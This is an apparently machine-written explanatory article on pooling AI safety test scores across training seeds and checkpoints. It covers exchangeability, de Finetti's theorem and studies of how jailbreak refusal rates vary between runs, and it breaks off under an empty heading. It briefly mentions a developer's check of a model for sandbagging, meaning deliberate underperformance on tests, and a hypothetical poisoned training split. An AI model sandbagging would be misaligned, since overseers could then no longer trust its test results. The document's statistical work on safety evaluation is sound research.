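# Pooling AI safety scores across training seeds and checkpoints: exchangeability and how to test it

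## What is being pooled, and what should the pooled score describe?

Pooling means combining the test results of several trained models into one score. In safety testing, that score is often a failure rate, the share of responses that a judge marks as unsafe. Training depends partly on chance, so a developer who trains twice on the same data gets two somewhat different models. Developers also save copies of a model during training. A pooled score is convenient, and it looks more precise than a single model's score because it is based on more responses. Whether it is more precise depends on how alike the models are and what the score should describe. Statisticians call models exchangeable when, roughly, knowing which label belongs to which model wouldn't help predict their results. This is a weaker condition than having the same failure rate, though people often confuse the two.

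### Runs, checkpoints and seeds

A language model consists of weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Training usually has two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. During post-training, the developer trains the base model further on example answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. The model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in this second stage.

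The recipe is everything about this procedure that the developer deliberately holds fixed: the data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment), the stages and the stopping rule. A training run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish. If the recipe starts from an existing base model, the run covers only post-training. A checkpoint is the saved weights of a run at one point in training. Developers also call this a "snapshot", as in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

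Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on each of two ordinary instruction data sets. They trained each of the four combinations of model and data set five times with different seeds, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Each combination gave five runs and 25 checkpoints. A single score for one combination could be any of three different averages, taken over the runs, the checkpoints or both.

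A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed yields the same sequence of random choices during training. The pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. The post-training seed fixes the random choices made during post-training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 base models, from three pretraining seeds on each of 25 text collections, and gave each model the same safety post-training with two different seeds, producing 150 models. Their post-training seed set only the order of the training examples. In other recipes it may also affect other choices, such as the answers that a model generates and then learns from in reinforcement learning.

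The sampling seed applies after training, when the model generates a response. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software repeatedly picks one at random until the response is complete. The sampling seed fixes those picks, and the temperature setting controls how often the software picks something other than the likeliest continuation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) studies only this kind of randomness. It tested fixed models on the same harmful prompts under different sampling seeds and temperatures, and found that a model could refuse a request in one draw and comply with it in another. "We used five seeds" can therefore mean five models or five sets of answers from one model, and readers need to know which to understand what was pooled.

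A training seed also does not completely determine a run, so it is best treated as a label for one. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their 75 base models twice more, using the same seed and identical starting weights. After post-training, the new models agreed with the original's, prompt by prompt, only slightly more than models from a different seed did.

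### Where the variation in a score comes from

When OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the hallucination rate in its blog post went from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported the changes for Fortune, and a company spokesperson told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points depending on "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". (A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions.) An engineer at the data company Snorkel AI, Vincent Sunn Chen, added the grader to the list. These are some of the layers at which a score can vary:

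| Layer | Index | What differs from one instance to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | none (fixed) | Data, architecture, hyperparameters, stages, stopping rule |
| Run | $r$ | Initial weights, data order and other chance events in training |
| Checkpoint | $t$ | How far the run has got |
| Prompt | $i$ | The request that the tester sends, and its wording |
| Sampled response | $k$ | The random picks in generating one answer |
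| Judge | $j$ | The person or model that marks the answer, and the instructions it follows |

Let $Y_{irt}$ be the verdict on a response to prompt $i$ by run $r$ at checkpoint $t$, where 1 means the judge marks the response unsafe and 0 means it does not. The indices $k$ and $j$ are needed only when a tester draws several responses to one prompt or uses several judges. Let $p_{irt}$ be the probability that a freshly sampled response to that prompt is marked unsafe. The list of these probabilities over all prompts is the model's per-prompt profile, and their average over the whole pool of prompts is its true failure rate, $\theta_{rt}$. Testers don't observe $\theta_{rt}$ directly, so they estimate it with the fraction of responses marked unsafe.

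That observed fraction differs from $\theta_{rt}$ partly because of which prompts the tester drew and partly because of which answers the model gave. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two sources of error data noise and prediction noise, and they add up to the total noise of a test on one model. The tester can easily measure prediction noise by asking the same questions again with a different sampling seed. This does not measure data noise, because the questions stay the same.

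The automated judge is another source of error, and training more runs does not reduce it, because the same judge scores every run. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of a judge's instructions and found that wording alone moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points on a single judge model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave three judges 141 items from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement between judges over particular items for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The sample of prompts was small, and these shares might differ elsewhere. Chang and colleagues also found a large error in their own judge, which put the mean rate of non-refusal on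 jailbreak prompts at 52.8%. Correcting that rate with an audit of the judge's labels lowered it to 27.8%.

Messing's statistical model has terms for the item, the wording, the temperature, the model and the repeated call. It treats the tested model as a fixed choice, however, and has no term for the chance events that produced that model rather than another. That missing term is the important one for anyone reporting one score for several runs.

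### The released model and the recipe

A safety score can support two kinds of claim. The released-model claim is about the particular weights that people will use. If the developer releases run $r^*$ at its final checkpoint $T$, this claim concerns only $\theta_{r^*T}$. The recipe claim is about what the training recipe tends to produce. It covers the average $\mu$ of $\theta_{rT}$ over all the runs the recipe might yield, and how widely the runs vary around that average. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs the released-model claim, but someone comparing two safety training methods needs the recipe claim, because later models will come from other runs.

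*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an "artifact", one trained model, from the "procedure" that created it. Most research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, used a single set of weights, so it was hard to know whether a finding was due to BERT's design or to chance in one training run. The researchers trained 25 new copies that differed only in initial weights and data order. They proposed scoring the procedure by its average over seeds, estimated by averaging the scores of the individual runs.

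NIST, the American standards agency, makes a similar distinction about questions rather than runs. Its *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A single percentage can estimate either, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes the chance variation in which questions were chosen for the benchmark. If runs take the place of questions, the released-model claim resembles benchmark accuracy and the recipe claim resembles generalized accuracy.

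System cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model, mostly make claims about the released model. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. But "the released model" can be ambiguous. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a test may concern the weights alone or the weights plus safeguards. A model can also change after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the values OpenAI publishes at launch reflect the version it evaluated at that time, and that later versions may give different values.

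Authors who average over runs are often less explicit about what the score describes. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), a small paper outside safety on a program that ranks retrieved pieces of past conversation, is a useful exception. Its headline score of 0.6560 is an average over five seeds, and the authors did not keep the five checkpoints. Users can instead download a seed-7 checkpoint trained with the same recipe. The authors call the headline score a "method-level" estimate and tell users to expect the download's result to be consistent with it but not identical.

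Some ways of pooling serve neither claim. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) lists eleven checkpoints. Six are independent runs of the main recipe, a seventh continues one of those six through an additional stage of training, and the other four were trained on a smaller training set. The paper warns that treating all eleven as seeds of one recipe gives "numbers that describe no model that was actually trained". Strictly speaking, that is true of any average over different runs, but an average over the six still estimates something about the main recipe, while an average over all eleven does not describe any one recipe.

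Large developers mix checkpoints too. To check Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test), Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a mixture that included the final snapshot and two partly trained ones, according to the system card quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the commentator thezvi. This seems reasonable as a search for any sign of sandbagging, since it covers more versions of the model. But a rate computed from the same mixture would not be the released model's rate.

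### What other runs can tell about the released one

Write the failure rate of a run as the recipe's average plus that run's own deviation:

$$\theta_{rT} = \mu + b_r$$

A test of run 1 is a noisy measurement of $\mu + b_1$. It is direct evidence for the recipe claim because run 1 is one of the runs the recipe produces. If the developer releases run 4, applying the test to that model takes two inferences, first from run 1 to $\mu$ and then from $\mu$ to $\mu + b_4$. If the chance events of the two runs are independent, the test of run 1 gives no information about $b_4$. Sending run 1 a million prompts would determine its failure rate almost exactly but leave $b_4$ as uncertain as before.

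Other runs provide indirect evidence about the released-model claim. Several of them together show how large the deviations tend to be, and so how far the released model is likely to be from the average. This can help a good deal if the developer has tested the released model on only a few prompts, though how much it helps depends on the size of the deviations. If every $b_r$ is zero, the runs are homogeneous, the two claims have the same answer, and a response from any run is as informative as a response from the released one.

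On most tasks, the original BERT scored between the lowest and highest of the 25 copies that Sellam and colleagues trained, so the copies were a fair guide to its performance. But it beat all 25 at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and it did worse than they did on a reading test. Differences in training may explain some of this, since the exact original data were no longer available.

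A released model is a single draw from its training recipe, and testing it more thoroughly does not add another draw. Chang and colleagues compared text collections by the failure rates of the models trained on them. When they used one model per collection, 23.4% of comparisons gave the opposite order from the averages of all six models.

### Five runs and one number

In this invented example, a developer runs the post-training stage of one recipe five times, with a different seed each time, and tests the final checkpoint of each run on 400 harmful requests. The developer draws a fresh set of requests for each run from one large pool, takes one response to each request, and uses the same judge throughout.

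| Run | Requests | Unsafe responses | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8 | 2.00% |
| 2 | 400 | 12 | 3.00% |
| 3 | 400 | 10 | 2.50% |
| 4 | 400 | 30 | 7.50% |
| 5 | 400 | 15 | 3.75% |
| All | 2,000 | 75 | 3.75% |

The developer reports a failure rate of 3.75%. What does it describe?

The pooled rate describes a service that sends each request to one of the five models at random, which hardly anyone would build. It can also serve as an estimate of $\mu$. Every run had the same number of requests, so 75 out of 2,000 equals the plain average of the five observed rates. However, this estimate is based on 2,000 responses from only five runs, and reporting it as "75 in 2,000" leaves out the number of runs.

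How accurately the pooled rate of 3.75% describes the released model depends on which run the developer releases. Run 5 happens to match it exactly. Run 1 did better, with 8 unsafe responses where the pooled rate implies 15. Run 4 had 30, so users of run 4 who read "3.75%" would see half the rate that the developer measured for that model.

All of this takes the observed rates at face value, but 400 responses is a small sample when failures are this rare. Each run also got its own draw of requests, so run 4 may have received harder ones, or it may have failed more often by chance. If all five runs share one true failure rate, 3.75% is the best single estimate for each of them. If run 4 really is worse, 3.75% is an average over models with different failure rates, and a developer who ships run 4 should not quote it as that model's rate.

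## What does it mean for training runs to be exchangeable?

The developer in the invented example numbered the five runs 1 to 5, in the order their seeds appeared in a list. The developer regards the runs as exchangeable if shuffling that list before anyone tested the models would not have changed any of the developer's predictions. The 30 unsafe responses from run 4 suggest that the runs fail at different rates, but the runs can still be exchangeable because nobody could have guessed from the number 4 that this would be the bad run.

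### The definition

Let $Z_r$ be the test result of run $r$, for example its number of unsafe responses. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the results exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the labels,

$$(Z_1,\ldots,Z_n)\stackrel{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

The symbol $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that both lists have the same joint probability distribution. For the five runs, exchangeability requires that the counts 8, 12, 10, 30 and 15 were as likely to occur in that order as in any of the other 119 possible orders. Someone who knows the five counts, but not which run produced each one, should therefore give each run a one-in-five chance of having produced the 30.

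The definition concerns what the developer can predict before seeing the results. After the test, the developer knows that run 4 did badly and will expect it to do worse than run 1 in a second test. That expectation comes from the results, so it doesn't mean that the runs weren't exchangeable before the test.

The same units can be exchangeable in one quantity and not in another, as Lindley and Novick (1979) point out in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*. If the first two training runs used slower machines, for example, the runs might be exchangeable in their failure rates but not in how long they took. The five counts above are comparable only because every run received 400 requests. If run 5 had received 800, its label would help predict its count, although the failure rates $\theta_r$ could still be exchangeable.

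### Exchangeable, i.i.d. and homogeneous

Statisticians more often assume that results are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that each result, taken alone, has the same probability distribution. Independent means that knowing one result doesn't help predict another. All i.i.d. results are exchangeable, but exchangeable results need not be independent.

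Training runs usually aren't independent for a developer who doesn't yet know how safe the recipe is. If run 1 fails on 2% of requests, the developer will expect a fairly low rate from run 2 as well. The first run did not physically affect the second, but it provided information about the recipe they share. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, make the general point about random sampling that a probability model in which the observations are fully independent does not allow learning from them.

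Homogeneous runs all have the same true failure rate, $\theta_1=\theta_2=\cdots=\theta_n$. Runs can be identically distributed without being homogeneous. They then have the same chance of ending up at any given failure rate but can end up at different ones, just as two fair dice usually show different numbers.

| Claim about the runs | Meaning | Can the true failure rates differ? | Does one run's result help predict another's? |
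|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | The labels don't help predict the results | Yes | Usually |
| I.i.d. | Each run is a separate draw from one known distribution | Yes | No |
| Homogeneous | All runs have one true failure rate | No | Yes, if nobody knows the rate yet |

People who ask whether runs are homogeneous usually want to know whether their failure rates are equal. Runs with equal failure rates and equally long tests have exchangeable failure counts, so homogeneity in this sense is a stronger claim than exchangeability. However, *Exchangeability and Data Analysis* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1993) offers "similarity" and "homogeneity" as other words for exchangeability.

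### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found the link between exchangeability and failure rates. As *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes, he proved it in 1929 for outcomes that can only be 0 or 1. If an infinite sequence of such outcomes $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ is exchangeable, then for any first $n$ of them

$$P(X_1=x_1,\ldots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\pi(\theta),\qquad s=x_1+\cdots+x_n$$

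The expression $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}$ is the probability of the sequence if each outcome is an independent toss of a coin that lands on 1 with probability $\theta$. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of $\theta$, weighted by a distribution $\pi$. An exchangeable sequence therefore behaves as if someone picked a coin at random and kept tossing it. Conversely, any sequence generated this way is exchangeable, and *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives the result as an "if and only if".

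If a tester draws requests for a single run at random from a large pool, their order doesn't matter, so the verdicts on the run's responses are exchangeable. The run corresponds to the coin, $\theta$ is its failure rate, and $\pi$ describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. As the number of responses grows, the tester's estimate of $\theta$ settles more closely around the observed rate, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes.

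The same reasoning applies one level up, to the runs. A general version of the theorem, which Fortini and Petrone also present, covers results of any kind and replaces the coin with a whole distribution. Let $G$ be the distribution of failure rates that a recipe produces. If the runs are exchangeable, the developer can treat their rates as independent draws from $G$ and remain uncertain about $G$ itself:

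$$\theta_r \mid G \sim G,\qquad X_{rk}\mid \theta_r \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_r)$$

Here $X_{rk}$ is the verdict on response $k$ of run $r$, and "Bernoulli" means a single coin toss. If $G$ puts all its weight on one value, the runs are homogeneous. The theorem doesn't require this, so runs can differ and still be exchangeable. Many statisticians assume exchangeability without using the word. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) explains that treating data as i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution, with a prior over that distribution, is logically equivalent to assuming that the data are exchangeable.

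The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose a developer splits a training set into five parts and randomly assigns one part to each of five training runs. One part contains poisoned documents, so exactly one run will be unsafe. Each run is equally likely to be that one, which makes the five outcomes exchangeable. But once the developer finds the unsafe run, the other four are certain to be safe. A mixture of coins can't produce this pattern, because in a mixture one failure never makes the next less likely. The sequence also can't continue, since there is no sixth part.

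This is hardly a problem for ordinary seeds. The developer could run the recipe thousands more times with new seeds, so the five existing runs are the start of a much longer exchangeable sequence. According to *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, the coin picture is approximately right for the first $k$ results out of $n$ when $k$ is small compared with $n$.

### Why seeds are exchangeable by design

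Suppose one of the developer's five seeds leads to a model that fails on 11% of requests, and the other four lead to models that fail on 1%. If the developer draws lots to decide which seed goes to which run number, run 4 is as likely to get the bad seed as any other run. The runs are exchangeable because the developer assigned the seeds at random, and they would be exchangeable no matter how much the models' failure rates differed.

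Few developers choose seeds at random. They use 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, or start with 42. Treating the runs as exchangeable then depends on the seed number having no meaning of its own. That is a safe assumption about a random number generator, since seed 4 is not "more" of anything than seed 3. But if the developer tuned the learning rate using only seed 42, the chosen rate may suit that seed particularly well, and the run with seed 42 will tend to look better than runs with new seeds.

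Exchangeability also requires the runs to follow one recipe and be scored on the same test. Other differences between them, such as the machine or the date, must either have no effect on safety or be unrelated to the labels. The developer must report every run, or omit runs only for reasons unrelated to how safe they turned out to be.

Under these conditions, the developer may use a model in which failure rates vary between runs. Complete pooling, which adds up all 2,000 responses as if they came from one model, also requires homogeneity, meaning that all the runs have the same failure rate. This is because complete pooling treats every response as exchangeable with every other, even across runs. Exchangeability of runs only means that swapping whole runs, together with all their responses, leaves the joint probability unchanged. Swapping a single response from run 1 with one from run 4 can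 change the joint probability, because responses from the same run share a failure rate.

### A recipe that produces two kinds of run

Imagine a recipe whose runs fail on 1% of requests with probability 80% and on 11% with probability 20%. The average failure rate over runs is

$$0.8\times 0.01+0.2\times 0.11=0.03$$

If the developer knows nothing about a new run, the probability that it fails on its first request is 3%, even though no run has a failure rate of 3%.

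Now suppose it does fail on that request. The probability that it fails on two requests in a row is

$$0.8\times 0.01^2+0.2\times 0.11^2=0.0025$$

The probability of a second failure from the same run after a first is 0.0025 divided by 0.03, or 8.3%. This is higher than 3% because the first failure raises the probability that the run is one of the bad ones from 20% to 73%. If the developer already knows how the recipe behaves and sends the second request to a different run, the probability of failure is still 3%. These two situations can't be told apart in a pool of responses without run labels.

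The difference also affects how precise the pooled score is. Five runs with 400 responses each give 2,000 responses. If all of them came from one model with a failure rate of 3%, the standard error, which measures the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, would be about 0.4 percentage points. For this recipe it is about 1.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from how many of the five runs are bad. There is a 33% chance that none of them are, and the developer would then report a rate of around 1% for a recipe that averages 3%.

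### Runs in groups and tables of prompts by runs

A developer often knows something that divides the runs into groups. Lindley and Novick describe this as exchangeability in one quantity given another. For example, male patients might be exchangeable in recovery, and so might female patients, even if all the patients together are not. Runs that are exchangeable within groups but not across them are partially exchangeable. De Finetti also studied this case and, according to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), saw it as a form of reasoning by analogy.

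Suppose a developer post-trains several runs from base model A and several from base model B, and records for each run only whether it fails a release check. Partial exchangeability replaces the single coin with a pair:

$$\int\!\!\int \theta_A^{s_A}(1-\theta_A)^{n_A-s_A}\,\theta_B^{s_B}(1-\theta_B)^{n_B-s_B}\,d\pi(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of runs from base model A, $s_A$ is how many of them fail the check, and $\theta_A$ is the long-run share that would fail. The joint distribution $\pi$ expresses how alike the developer expects the two groups to be. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ must be equal, all the runs are exchangeable again. If they are independent, results from A don't help predict B. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and the more alike the groups are expected to be, the more results from one help predict the other.

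Post-training seeds nested in base models have this structure, as in the six models that Chang and colleagues trained for each text collection. If all six were exchangeable, a researcher could rearrange them in 720 ways. The nested structure allows only 48 of these, since a researcher may reorder the three base models and may swap the two post-training runs within each, but may not move one post-training run to a different base. One can write the failure rate of post-training run $s$ from base model $b$ as

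$$\theta_{bs}=\mu+a_b+c_{bs}$$

where $a_b$ is the deviation that all runs from base $b$ share and $c_{bs}$ is the run's own. The five runs of the invented example all start from one base model. They show how much $c$ varies, but they provide a single draw of $a$, and training fifty more runs from the same base would not provide another.

Prompts create a second kind of structure. If the developer in the invented example had sent the same 400 requests to all five runs, the verdicts would form a table with 400 rows and 5 columns. Rows and columns of such a table are exchangeable if reordering the rows, or reordering the columns, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Individual cells are not exchangeable, because a hard prompt may defeat several runs at once and a bad run may fail on many prompts. David Aldous and Douglas Hoover extended de Finetti's theorem to this case. For an infinite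 table, each verdict behaves like the output of a function

$$Y_{ir}=f(\alpha,\beta_i,\gamma_r,\varepsilon_{ir})$$

of independent random quantities, with $\alpha$ common to the whole table, $\beta_i$ belonging to the prompt, $\gamma_r$ to the run, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ to that prompt and run together.

Treating the rows (the prompts) as exchangeable needs its own justification, because the seeds can be exchangeable when the prompts are not. If the test has 200 requests about fraud and 200 about weapons, and the developer expects different results on the two, the prompts are exchangeable only within each category. Two runs can also be homogeneous in their overall failure rate but fail on different prompts. For example, one run might fail on 12 fraud requests and the other on 12 weapons requests, and their overall rates would still be homogeneous if these counts reflect the true rates.

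### Restarts, clusters and the best of five

Training runs can be exchangeable to someone who knows only their labels, 1 to 5, but not to someone who knows their history. Suppose a machine breaks down halfway through run 3, and the developer resumes training from the last saved checkpoint. If the breakdown had nothing to do with the model, and the saved files include the position in the data and the state of the random number generator, the restart is a chance event that could have happened to any run. Now suppose the developer restarted run 3 because training was going wrong, and skipped the data that seemed to cause the trouble. Before training, the labels were still uninformative, since any run might have needed this. But someone who has read the training log knows which run was in trouble, and may have good reason to expect a different safety result from it.

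A similar problem arises if runs 1 to 3 used an older hardware cluster, and runs 4 and 5 a newer one with a later version of the training software. Small rounding differences between the machines probably don't push failure rates in any particular direction, but a software update can change more than rounding. It is safer to assume that the runs are exchangeable only within each cluster. In the invented data, runs 4 and 5 have the two highest failure rates, so the developer would want to test whether the grouping matters before ignoring it.

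Choosing the best of five seeds also breaks exchangeability. The five runs are exchangeable before the test, but if the developer releases run 1 because it had the fewest unsafe responses, the label "the released run" depends on the results. Run 1's score of 2% is then probably somewhat too low, because the run was selected partly by luck. A fresh test of run 1 would remove that bias. The average of all five runs still estimates what the original recipe produces, but the developer is now following a different procedure, which is to train five models and keep the best. The difference is large for the two-kinds recipe above. A test with 400 requests would nearly always tell the two kinds apart, with about 4 failures expected from one and 44 from the other, so the procedure would release a bad model only when all five were bad, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. The released models would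 average very close to 1%, while the recipe averages 3%.

### Eleven checkpoints that are not eleven seeds

The eleven checkpoints in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* show how these distinctions work with real data. Pranav Aggarwal, an independent researcher, trained a small model to decline questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the price of bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. His main score is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines minus the share of answerable ones that it declines, in percentage points, so that 100 is perfect. On cryptocurrency questions, with a prompt that left room for reasoning, the scores were:

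| Group | How Aggarwal trained it | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main recipe | 540 cases, seeds 0 to 5 | 100, 88, 96, 100, 67, 62 |
| Preference stage | Further training of the seed-0 model | 100 |
| Smaller set | 516 cases, seeds 0 to 3 | 88, 46, 100, 46 |

The six runs of the main recipe are exchangeable in the ordinary sense because they differ only in their seed. Their scores are as much as 38 points apart. Some of that gap may be noise, since each score comes from 24 unanswerable questions, but the runs would be just as exchangeable if the whole gap were real.

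Aggarwal added seeds 3, 4 and 5 after a first draft because he thought three runs were too few to show a spread. That reason doesn't depend on the first three scores, so adding the seeds doesn't make the runs less exchangeable. If he had kept adding seeds until one gave a perfect score, the last seed would not have been exchangeable with the others, because it would always be the one with the perfect score. The two lowest scores both come from the later batch, but this happens one time in five if the order is random.

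The preference-stage checkpoint isn't exchangeable with the six independently seeded models. It continues training from the seed-0 model, so its score should resemble that model's more than any other's. The two scored 88 and 83 on weather questions, and both scored 100 on sports. Swapping the checkpoint's label with seed 3's would lose this connection. The checkpoint adds very little information about how much the recipe's results vary, unlike a seventh independent seed.

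The four runs on the smaller training set can be exchangeable with one another, but they follow a different recipe from the rest. Pooling them with the rest matters most under a rigid prompt format that left the model no room to reason. Under this format, Aggarwal counted how often each model "committed", meaning it chose to answer an unanswerable question. On cryptocurrency questions, the seven checkpoints from the 540-case training set committed 3.6% of the time on average, while two of the four smaller-set runs committed every time. Pooling all eleven gives 24%, a figure Aggarwal rejects.

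Even the two runs with the same 100% commitment rate on these questions failed differently. One chose to answer but never gave a probability, which Aggarwal regards as a breakdown of the output format. The other gave a definite probability every time, which is the harm he was trying to prevent. Anyone interested in that harm would need a different score to tell the two runs apart.

### A judgement or a hypothesis that one can test?

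De Finetti thought of exchangeability as a judgement. Fortini and Petrone illustrate his view with an urn that contains an unknown mixture of white and other balls. Someone who draws balls with replacement and considers their order irrelevant will reason as if the mixture had been chosen at random, even though it is fixed. Exchangeability describes how the person uses information. A finished model is like this urn, with a fixed failure rate that the tester doesn't know. Seeds are a little different because each new run produces a new failure rate by chance, but the distribution $G$ of those rates is also fixed and unknown.

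Lindley and Novick defend the judgement view with an example in which the data can't settle the matter. Of 80 patients, 40 received a treatment, and they recovered more often than the rest (50% versus 40%). But among the men and among the women separately, the untreated patients' recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher. The doctor had given the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often anyway, so a new patient should prefer no treatment. Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to plants, replacing the treatment with a white variety, recovery with a high yield, and sex with whether the plant grew tall. Now the white variety seems the better one to sow, although it does worse among both tall and short plants. Which units to treat as exchangeable therefore depends on how the numbers came about, which the table doesn't show. The same reversal could mislead a developer who tried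 a new safety method mainly on runs from a base model that was safer to begin with.

One critic of this view, in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a discussion on a statistics blog, objects that assuming exchangeability commits the analyst in advance to ignoring the order of the observations. The critic finds this unreasonable as a belief, though often useful for analysis. If failure rates rose steadily from run 1 to run 5, even a developer who had assumed exchangeability would probably suspect that something had drifted during training.

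Angelopoulos and colleagues treat exchangeability as a testable hypothesis. The researcher chooses a statistic in advance and computes it for every possible order of the results, including the actual one. The p-value is the share of these orders that give a value at least as large as the actual order does. If the results are exchangeable, the probability of a p-value of 5% or less is at most 5%, whichever statistic was chosen. With enough runs, a statistic that measures trend would reveal a steady rise over time. Five runs have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't be below 1 in 120.

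Draper and colleagues take a position between these two, asking how far such judgements can rest on data and how far on "pure faith". When a developer assigns seeds at random, the judgement requires very little faith, because random assignment makes the run numbers uninformative. For restarts, clusters and software versions, the developer has to judge whether the runs are exchangeable, and a test can show that this judgement was wrong but not that it was right.

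A test of this kind also can't detect unequal failure rates as such. Suppose the developer uses the variance of the five observed rates as the statistic. Shuffling the run labels doesn't change the variance, so all 120 orders give the same value and the p-value is 1, even if run 4 fails a hundred times as often as the others. To find out whether the rates differ, the developer has to shuffle individual responses between runs, which tests whether the runs are homogeneous.

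## How much do safety scores differ between runs of one recipe?

Exchangeable runs of a recipe can have similar or very different failure rates, so researchers have to measure how large the differences are. Few have repeated a safety recipe often enough to do so, and those who did used small models. Their runs of one recipe typically differed by a few percentage points in failure rate and did not all fail on the same prompts.

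Early research on differences between runs includes MultiBERTs, which trained 25 copies of BERT, and PolyPythias (van der Wal et al., 2025), which varied the pretraining seed of a more modern kind of language model. Chang and colleagues point out that neither collection includes a model trained to refuse. In the BERT models, a new pretraining seed changed the answers on ordinary language tasks less than a new fine-tuning seed did, but it did shift measures of bias. Chang and colleagues found that refusals depended much more on the pretraining run than on the post-training seed.

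### One hundred and fifty small models

Chang and colleagues' 150 models are nested as described earlier, with six models for each of 25 text collections. Only the text and the seeds varied, so each collection defines one recipe. Each model has about one billion weights, which is small by current standards.

The researchers sent every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, and sampled 20 responses to each prompt. An automated judge classified each response as a refusal or not. The study's failure rate is the share of responses that were not refusals, whether or not they would have helped anyone do harm.

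A model's per-prompt profile is then a list of 3,212 failure rates. To test whether two models fail on the same prompts, the researchers compute the Pearson correlation $r$ between their profiles. It is 1 if the profiles rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Each rate is estimated from only 20 responses, so sampling noise would keep the correlation below 1 even between two copies of one model.

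Charles Spearman published a correction for this kind of noise in 1904. It requires an estimate of how reliable each profile is. The researchers divide a model's 20 responses to each prompt into the odd-numbered and the even-numbered ones, which gives two profiles based on ten responses each. If $h$ is the correlation between these two halves, the reliability $\rho$ of the full profile and the corrected correlation of models $a$ and $b$ are

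$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h},\qquad r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

On the main text collection, the reliabilities were around 0.945. Models from the same pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930, or 0.984 after dividing by 0.945. Models from different pretraining runs had a raw correlation of 0.767, or 0.81 after the same adjustment.

The correction removes the noise from sampling responses but not the judge's errors. Correlation also doesn't reflect differences in overall failure rate. If one model failed ten percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their failure rates would still correlate perfectly across prompts. Whether the correlation between runs is high or low, their overall failure rates can be the same or different.

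### Which prompts a model fails on

Averaged over all 25 recipes, the results were:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation (95% interval) | If one model fails on a prompt at least 90% of the time, how often the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 (0.982 to 0.985) | 75.0% |
| Only the recipe | 0.811 (0.804 to 0.817) | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 (0.766 to 0.788) | 58.7% |

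Two models with the same recipe but different pretraining runs were almost as unlike each other, prompt by prompt, as two models trained on different text. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation between models by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlation fell at both steps in all 25 recipes.

Still, 0.811 is a high correlation, and models from different runs of one recipe tend to fail on the same prompts. On average, a pair of such models had only about seven prompts on which one failed at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%.

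The smaller differences are consistent enough to identify a run. The researchers took one post-trained model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then matched each run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct, and 98% were correct when the researchers used 50 randomly chosen prompts instead of the full set. The same method was much less accurate at identifying the text collection of an unfamiliar run, and was correct for 24 of 50 models.

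The researchers ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on each model. The same template ranked first for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. A developer who uses a safety test to find and fix one run's worst weakness may therefore find that the next run has a different one.

### How often a model fails

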